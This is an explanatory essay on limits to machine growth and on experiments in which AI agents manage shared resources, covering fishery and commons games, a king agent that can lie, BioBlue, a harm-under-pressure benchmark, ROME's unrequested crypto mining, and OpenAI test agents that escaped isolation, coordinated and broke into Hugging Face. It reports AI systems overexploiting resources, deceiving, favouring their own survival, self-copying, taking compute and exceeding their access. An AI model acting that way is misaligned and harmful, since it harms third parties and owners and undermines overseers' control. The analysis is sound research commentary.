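A yield of 40 watts per square metre is optimistic. Many of today's solar farms average nearer 10, partly because they leave gaps between panels. At 10 watts, 1,000 TW would take two-thirds of all land. Even at 40 watts, covering every continent would supply only about 6,000 TW. An industry that relied on solar power would therefore take people's farmland before it made the Earth too hot for them, unless it floated its panels on the sea, which would shade marine life.

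### Which limit comes first

If machines run on fossil fuels, carbon dioxide becomes a problem well before waste heat does. Balbi and Lingam put humanity's waste heat today at about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added. The gap exists because carbon dioxide keeps trapping heat for centuries after the fuel is burned.

Gas-fired power stations generating 1 TW of electricity release about 3.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and each trillion tonnes warms the Earth by about 0.45 °C. If the stations also release 2 TW of heat, that heat would warm the Earth by about 0.003 °C, but only while they were running. The warming from their carbon dioxide exceeds this after about two years and keeps building up.

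Water is the easiest of the four limits to avoid. At about 310 TW, data centres cooled entirely by evaporating fresh water would need as much of it as people now draw from rivers, lakes and the ground. They could use seawater or air instead, though that would take more money or energy.

The next table lists the limits. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and each row assumes that data centres grow by 15% a year and rely entirely on the source or method named.

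| Limit | Threshold | Data-centre power | Years from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Carbon dioxide from gas-fired power adds 1 °C | 90 TW | 53 |
| Land | Solar farms yielding 10 watts per square metre cover an area equal to all cropland | 160 TW | 57 |
| Water | Cooling evaporates as much fresh water as people now draw | 310 TW | 62 |
| Heat | Added heat equals 1% of absorbed sunlight | 1,200 TW | 72 |

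Emissions are the first limit on an industry that runs on fossil fuels, and land is the first limit on one that runs on solar power. Heat is the first limit only if the industry uses a compact energy source, such as nuclear fission or fusion, and doesn't depend on fresh water for cooling. Many people would suffer much earlier than these dates, because machines would compete with them for the best sites and the nearest rivers long before the machines used as much as the whole world does.

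All four dates fall within 20 years of one another, so their order isn't very important. An industry that solved its emissions problem and kept growing would soon reach the next limit.

### Gray goo

The most extreme scenario for machine growth comes from nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler described tiny machines that could copy themselves and warned that they might spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. He called this the "gray goo" problem.

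Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated how fast self-copying machines could consume life on Earth. Living things contain about a trillion tonnes of carbon. If a single machine and all its descendants copied themselves every 100 seconds, they could in theory turn that carbon into more machines in about two hours. Drifting around the world on the wind from one starting point would take them about a month, but someone could avoid that delay by releasing them in many places.

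Waste heat is a much tighter limit. Freitas assumes that building each kilogram of machines releases about 100 megajoules. To keep the warming to about 4 °C, the machines would have to take around 20 months to consume all living matter. If they went faster, they would heat the planet more and people could detect them sooner. He argues that this would leave time to respond if people were watching for the machines and had prepared defences.

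Freitas's figures imply a heat output of roughly 10,000 TW. Balbi and Lingam's formula gives nearly 6 °C of warming for that output, which is higher than Freitas's estimate because he counts sunlight that the Earth reflects as if it were absorbed. The machines might therefore be easier to notice than he thought, but the warming would also do more damage.

The time limit depends heavily on how efficient the machines are. If they released only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which Drexler thought possible in theory, the final round of copying could take about 14 hours with the same warming. Freitas knew of no design that efficient. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, endorsed the programmer Hal Finney's objection that it was odd to imagine defensive machines that check every cell on the planet alongside attackers less efficient than green plants. McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on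 Grey Goo problem*, questioned whether the heat would have to slow the attackers at all.

Freitas's paper is also relevant to Critch's story, in which automated companies use up oxygen. He estimates that burning a mass of sugar equal to all living matter would use only about 0.5% of the oxygen in the air. His figures for coal imply that burning all of it would use 2% to 5%. Machines would need some other process to suffocate us, such as the reaction in Russell's ocean example.

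In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wishes he had picked a "less appealingly alliterative term" than "grey goo" and calls the scenario "an obsolete distraction". Runaway copying is physically possible, but small factories that can't copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody has an incentive to build anything like the goo. He thinks the chief danger is how people competing with one another will choose to use powerful technology. The lack of incentive is a good reason to expect no accident with tiny machines, but an industry of ordinary robots and factories could also copy itself, more slowly, and would face the same limits on heat and land.

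### Computing in orbit

Some companies want to move computing off the planet. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million computing satellites for a network called Starmind. Voice&Data's *SpaceX gets US clearance for 1 mn orbital data centre satellites* (2026) reports that the satellites would orbit at altitudes of 500 to about 1,000 kilometres. SpaceX must launch the first by November 2033 and complete the network by November 2040. The commission deferred part of the application, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026).

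SpaceX may never launch that many. Only about 17,000 satellites exist now, and operators sometimes request more than they intend to use, according to HeadTopics' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center* (2026). Rivals, including Amazon's satellite business, have suggested that deployment could take centuries, according to Mathur's *Data centres in space?* The FCC's chairman rejected the criticism.

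Putting machines in orbit would, in principle, ease all four limits. A satellite in near-constant sunlight needs no farmland, fuel or cooling water, and it radiates its heat into space. Some of that heat would still reach the Earth, which fills about 30% of the sky around a satellite at 500 kilometres. Engineers could reduce this by turning the radiators edge-on to the planet.

The difficulty is the number of satellites needed. A million satellites supplying 100 kilowatts each would provide 0.1 TW, nearly twice what data centres used in 2025. If data centre demand grew by 15% a year, it would rise by 0.1 TW in seven or eight years. Supplying 1,000 TW would take 10 billion such satellites.

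People or machines would also have to make the satellites on the Earth and launch them from it. Suppose that making and launching a satellite takes as much energy as it generates in a year. A network growing by 15% a year would then need about 14% as much power on the ground as it supplied in orbit. It would reach the Earth's heat limit about 15 years later than an industry that built and ran the same computers on the ground. But a network that doubled every year would need about 70% as much power on the ground as in orbit, and would reach the limit only about 15 months later. Computing in orbit would therefore do little to delay the limit for fast-growing machines unless they also moved their mines and factories into space.

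## What AI systems have done with resources in tests and in use

No AI system yet runs mines, power stations or satellites by itself, so there is no direct evidence of how one would choose between its own growth and a habitable planet. Researchers have instead put language models in charge of small simulated resources, or made them choose between meeting a target and protecting an ecosystem. In two cases that nobody had designed to test this, AI agents took real computing power or broke into real computers without being asked. The results bear mainly on two premises of Price's warning: that machines' goals leave people out, and that those goals require resources people need.

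### Five agents and a lake

The best-known test is from 2024. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, put five copies of a language model in charge of a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's limit, so if $h$ is the stock and $c$ the total catch, next month's stock is

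$$\min\big(100,\; 2(h-c)\big).$$

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. Starting from a full lake, the agents can catch 10 tons each every month indefinitely. If they take 15 tons each, the lake starts the next month half full, and the same catch again would empty it. Piatti and colleagues also built a shared pasture and a polluted river with the same mathematics.

Each model had five runs in each of the three settings. GPT-4o, the best of the 15 models, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6. Most of the others never lasted the 12 months, and the smaller ones usually ruined the resource in the first month.

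Piatti and colleagues found more evidence that the failures came from poor foresight than from greed. When they asked the models individually how much to take, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time, and the models that did better on this question also kept the resource going longer. In another experiment, they added a sentence to the agents' memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, there would be less next month. Groups with this sentence lasted four months longer on average. The sentence gave the agents a fact but no new values, so at least some of the failures came from not seeing the consequences. But a selfish agent would also find the fact useful, so the improvement doesn't show that the models cared about one another or the fish.

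Piatti and colleagues tested indifference more directly by adding a newcomer to four GPT-4o agents that had already settled into a routine. They told the newcomer to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%, although in some runs the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less. The experiment shows how much damage one indifferent agent can do, but it doesn't show whether an agent would become indifferent without being told to.

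### What the repetitions found

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery test with three runs per model, and the same models passed and failed as before. A newer model, DeepSeek-V3, kept fish in the lake in every run. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month of every run, but lasted the whole year when it was given the sentence about everyone's catches.

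Curvo and colleagues also replaced the lake with a shared house where rubbish piles up and the agents have to spend time removing it. They say the mathematics is equivalent, yet most of the models that had ruined the lake kept the house fit to live in all year. Some groups discussed taking turns, which they had never done with the fish. Perhaps the training data included a lot about household chores. The models' behaviour depended on the story as well as the quantities, so their catches in a fishing game are a poor guide to how they would treat a real fishery.

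Newer models don't always do better. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) made the fishery harsher. Each agent needed to catch seven units a round and starved if it fell short after its savings ran out. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, played five runs each. A full lake could supply 50 units a round and the agents needed 35, but they got through all 12 rounds without a starvation in only 52.5% of runs. That rose to 75% when the agents could write binding rules and vote on them, though the improvement was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. In a version where the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units a round, one run in 40 succeeded with rules and none succeeded without them.

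The agents often proposed removing a member to save the rest, then usually voted the proposal down. To find out why, Rehm ran 5,760 votes under varying conditions on one fixed proposal to remove a named agent permanently. When food was scarcest, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and adding one telling them to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. The agents reported an ethical concern on over 90% of ballots under every condition.

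Some of Rehm's results resemble the self-protection that Omohundro expected of capable systems. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, voted for its own proposals 85% of the time when they would remove another agent, but only 3% of the time when they would remove the model itself. However, one sentence can nearly eliminate this tendency, so it is far less robust than the drive Omohundro described. The agents' stated concern stayed high however they voted, which is a reason not to rely on it.

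### Giving one agent the power to take everything

The agents in these fisheries all have equal power, while the machine in Price's warning is stronger than everyone else. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, therefore gave one agent more power than the rest. Four copies of a model share a pool that starts at $120 and regrows like the fish. In each round, an agent earns

$$\frac{z}{3} + \frac{P}{4},$$

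where $z$ is what it takes and $P$ is what everyone leaves behind. In any single round an agent earns more by taking more, but if they all do this the pool collapses.

In one version, a "boss" chooses after seeing what the other three have taken, but faces the same $30 limit. In another, a "king" can take everything that is left. In the last, the king can also lie to the others about how much there is. The table gives the percentage of runs that lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs for each entry.

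| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all 11 models that Borah tested, the survival rate with a king was 73% lower on average than with equal power.

When GPT-4o-mini played as king, it took about 96% of what was left, which ended the game almost at once. In a separate quiz, it correctly answered every question about how much an agent could sustainably take, so ignorance explains the overuse here less well than it did in 2024.

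This was bad for the king too. Suppose the other three agents take $45 of the $120. A king that takes the remaining $75 earns 25 and ends the game. A king that takes $15 leaves $60, which grows back to $120, so the king earns 20 every round and 240 over the game. Thompson's patient ruler, who taxes instead of stealing, would have done the second. GPT-4o-mini pursued its goal badly even though it had the relevant knowledge.

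In the surviving runs that Borah shows, GPT-4o and o3, the better kings, took little until the last round and then took a large share. This is the best strategy under the payoff rule, because nothing is left to protect once the game is about to end. It suggests that their earlier restraint was at least partly strategic, and people relying on such a ruler would want to know what it would do when it no longer needed them.

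Borah modelled the game on a 2011 experiment in which a king also undermined cooperation among human players, so the effect isn't unique to machines. GPT-4o's kings came closest to the human ones, while smaller models took three to four times as much. The agents couldn't talk, punish the king or form alliances, and their instructions stated the payoff. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models may misuse power they already have, but it didn't test whether they would seek power.

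### One goal crowding out the others

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) compared models trained by rewarding success at tasks, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained mainly on people's ratings of their answers. The researchers expected the first group to pursue more instrumental goals. In some early experiments, a model with the task of making money tried to copy itself. Copies would help it make money, so this is the sort of plan Omohundro predicted. A few such cases show that models can come up with these plans, but not how often they would carry them out with real money and computers.

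*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether a language model can stop when it has enough. The tests borrow from biology, where an animal needs water but would die if it drank without limit. The model has to manage a renewable resource, keep one quantity near a target, keep several near their targets at once, or balance two goals with diminishing returns. In the original version, two small models went through ten trials of 100 steps each.

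The models understood the instructions and often did well for many steps, but then overshot targets they were supposed to stay near, or kept increasing one quantity and ignored the others. Sometimes they began repeating their own earlier actions.

The test with diminishing benefits is the most relevant to the furniture factory. In the earlier calculation, a machine left people a share of the land if it placed a very high value on the last of the land. Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave the models goals that similarly rewarded balance, but the models sometimes abandoned the balance anyway. Writing a moderate goal is not enough if the system stops following it partway through a long task. The result also makes Heylighen's picture of minds with many partial values less reassuring, since one value may crowd out the rest over time.

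The cause of the drift is less clear. A language model works by continuing a text, so after ten increases in a row it may simply produce another. Pihlakas and Kuriakose reply that the failures are too systematic to be mere confusion, because they repeatedly resemble the behaviour of a runaway maximiser. Both explanations could be true, and the resource would be depleted in either case. But if repetition is the cause, summarising the history or restarting the model every few steps might fix the problem, whereas neither would stop a machine whose goal was to acquire more. Results from two small models are also weak evidence about the systems that companies now use for long tasks.

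### A target against an ecosystem

The test closest to Price's concern for the environment appeared in October 2026. Northen and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the greenwash*, gave models operational decisions with at least one option that served everyone's interests and at least one that did irreversible harm for a short-term gain. They then raised the pressure to meet an assigned target in six steps. An open model from the Qwen3 family gave these results:

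| Pressure on the model | Harmful choices out of 22 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A performance target | 0 |
| The target as the only measure of success | 2 |
| A threat of decommissioning | 3 |
| An instruction to ignore side effects | 14 |
| Maximum pressure | 17 |

A few direct questions about nature would not have revealed the problem with this model. Thorstad's short conversation with GPT-4o could likewise have failed to reveal a problem.

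The threat of decommissioning added only one harmful choice, while the instruction to ignore side effects added 11. These results fit obedience to a bad instruction much better than self-protection. They give more support to critics who say that owners set the goals than to people who expect machines to fight for survival. Northen and Wang got a similar result when they told the model to talk warmly about sustainability but let the near-term business figures decide. It chose the harmful option in 20 of the 22 cases with no other pressure.

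They also scored 21 models that companies already offer to customers. The score is roughly the average share of harmful choices over the six steps, with the first and last steps counting half as much as the others. Scores ranged from 0 to 0.927. By that formula, a model that made no harmful choices when under no pressure could score at most 0.9, so the worst model must have chosen irreversible harm in at least a quarter of the cases without pressure.

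Two of Anthropic's Claude models scored zero, but Claude models had helped write the scenarios, which Northen and Wang acknowledge could favour models of the same family. They ran each test only once. The Qwen model's score moved from 0.250 to 0.196 when they changed only the version of a software library, so small differences between models mean little. They also keep the scenarios private to stop developers from training on them, so outsiders can't judge how realistic the scenarios are.

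The large differences are still informative. Northen and Wang further trained copies of the Qwen model on texts about outcomes that are good for people, nature and AI together. After the lightest training, the model made one harmful choice in 22 cases under maximum pressure, down from 17. It still went ahead in all 16 cases where that was right, such as controlling crop pests, so the training hadn't made it uselessly cautious. More intensive training worked less well, leaving seven harmful choices. So concern for living things in these models can be shallow, but developers can strengthen it, at least in hypothetical decisions.

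### Mining nobody asked for

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an AI agent for tasks such as planning a trip. ROME's developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for actions that lead to success. They reported that during training it used some of their processors to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to.

The mining closely resembles the shipping company's agent renting extra servers, but it is harder to explain by the owners' goals alone. The developers wanted the processors for training, so the mining worked against their goal. Mining also makes money, which helps with almost any goal.

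But the mining counts as an instrumental goal only if it served some further goal, and the mining alone doesn't show that it did. A system in training tries many actions, and it has learned from a great deal of human writing about computers, some of it about cryptocurrency, so it could have started mining without any plan to spend the proceeds. The account also comes from the system's developers, and someone independent should check it, as with the shipping company's account.

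### The attack on Hugging Face

The other case was much larger. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

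METR thought the agents were apparently trying to learn how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers. They took access and information, not money or electricity, and seem to have done so because it would help with their assigned task. This didn't require them to dislike Hugging Face or care about their own survival. The company was in the way of something useful, which is how Price explained the gorillas' trouble.

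The attack by OpenAI's agents on another company is also the clearest evidence so far that agents can take things that neither their owner nor anyone else wanted them to take. The attack was not OpenAI's goal, and the company moved to contain the agents when it found out. But OpenAI had set them to practise hacking and failed to keep them in, which made the attack possible, so critics can fairly hold the company responsible.

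The 700 agents were closely related and in contact with one another, so for estimating how often this will happen, they are closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. But the case does show that a tendency nobody noticed in one agent can appear in hundreds at the same time.

### The lesson of the chimpanzees

Sceptics think researchers read too much into results like these. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming", the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits to other animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for, and that AI research should avoid the same mistakes.

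In the most famous case, trainers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim. He seemed to form sentences until the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied the video recordings and concluded that Nim was mostly responding to his teachers' cues.

Prompts can also supply cues. When a model ignores side effects after being instructed to, we learn little about what it would do otherwise. Rehm's agents looked self-sacrificing or selfish depending on a single sentence in the prompt. The fishing games also gave the models the role of people who live by fishing, so some of the greed may be an imitation of how people behave in stories about overfishing. The evidence of ROME's mining is so far anecdotal.

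The criticism by Summerfield and colleagues applies less well to experiments with good controls. Piatti and colleagues compared groups that could talk with groups that couldn't, and found that the silent ones overused the resource by 22%. Rehm compared proposals to remove an agent with otherwise matching proposals to help one. Northen and Wang checked that their trained models weren't refusing everything. These comparisons let researchers identify what changed the behaviour, which was often the wording.

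That is reassuring only if people always word their instructions well. Managers tell staff to hit a target and not to worry about anything else, and they will say the same to AI agents. A model that will destroy a wetland on such an instruction is a threat to the wetland even if it has no goals of its own. Nim's trainers were wrong about grammar, but he did make the signs, so the chimpanzee comparison is a good reason to doubt claims about what a system wants but a much weaker reason to doubt records of what it did.

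### Assigned goals and goals of a system's own

Most of this evidence shows systems pursuing assigned goals too far or badly. Qwen's harmful choices served the target it had been given. Borah's kings had a payoff to maximise, and the models in *BioBlue* had several quantities to keep in balance. METR also traces the Hugging Face attack to the test the agents were taking. These agents sometimes pursued things for their usefulness, as in Thorstad's second claim, but none came near the catastrophic pursuit in his third.

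This fits Russell's concern about badly specified human goals much better than Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that machines will have strange purposes. Soares would answer, as he does about chatbots, that a machine with such purposes would also look helpful in tests. If so, the tests can't support his view either.

ROME is the main exception, because mining took processors away from its assigned work. Even there, a habit left over from training is at least as plausible an explanation as a goal. Researchers could test which is right by varying the circumstances. If an agent mined only when mining was easy, habit would be the better explanation. Researchers would have good reason to conclude that it had a goal of its own if it found new ways to get money after they blocked the old one, moved the money somewhere safe and later spent it on something unrelated to its task.
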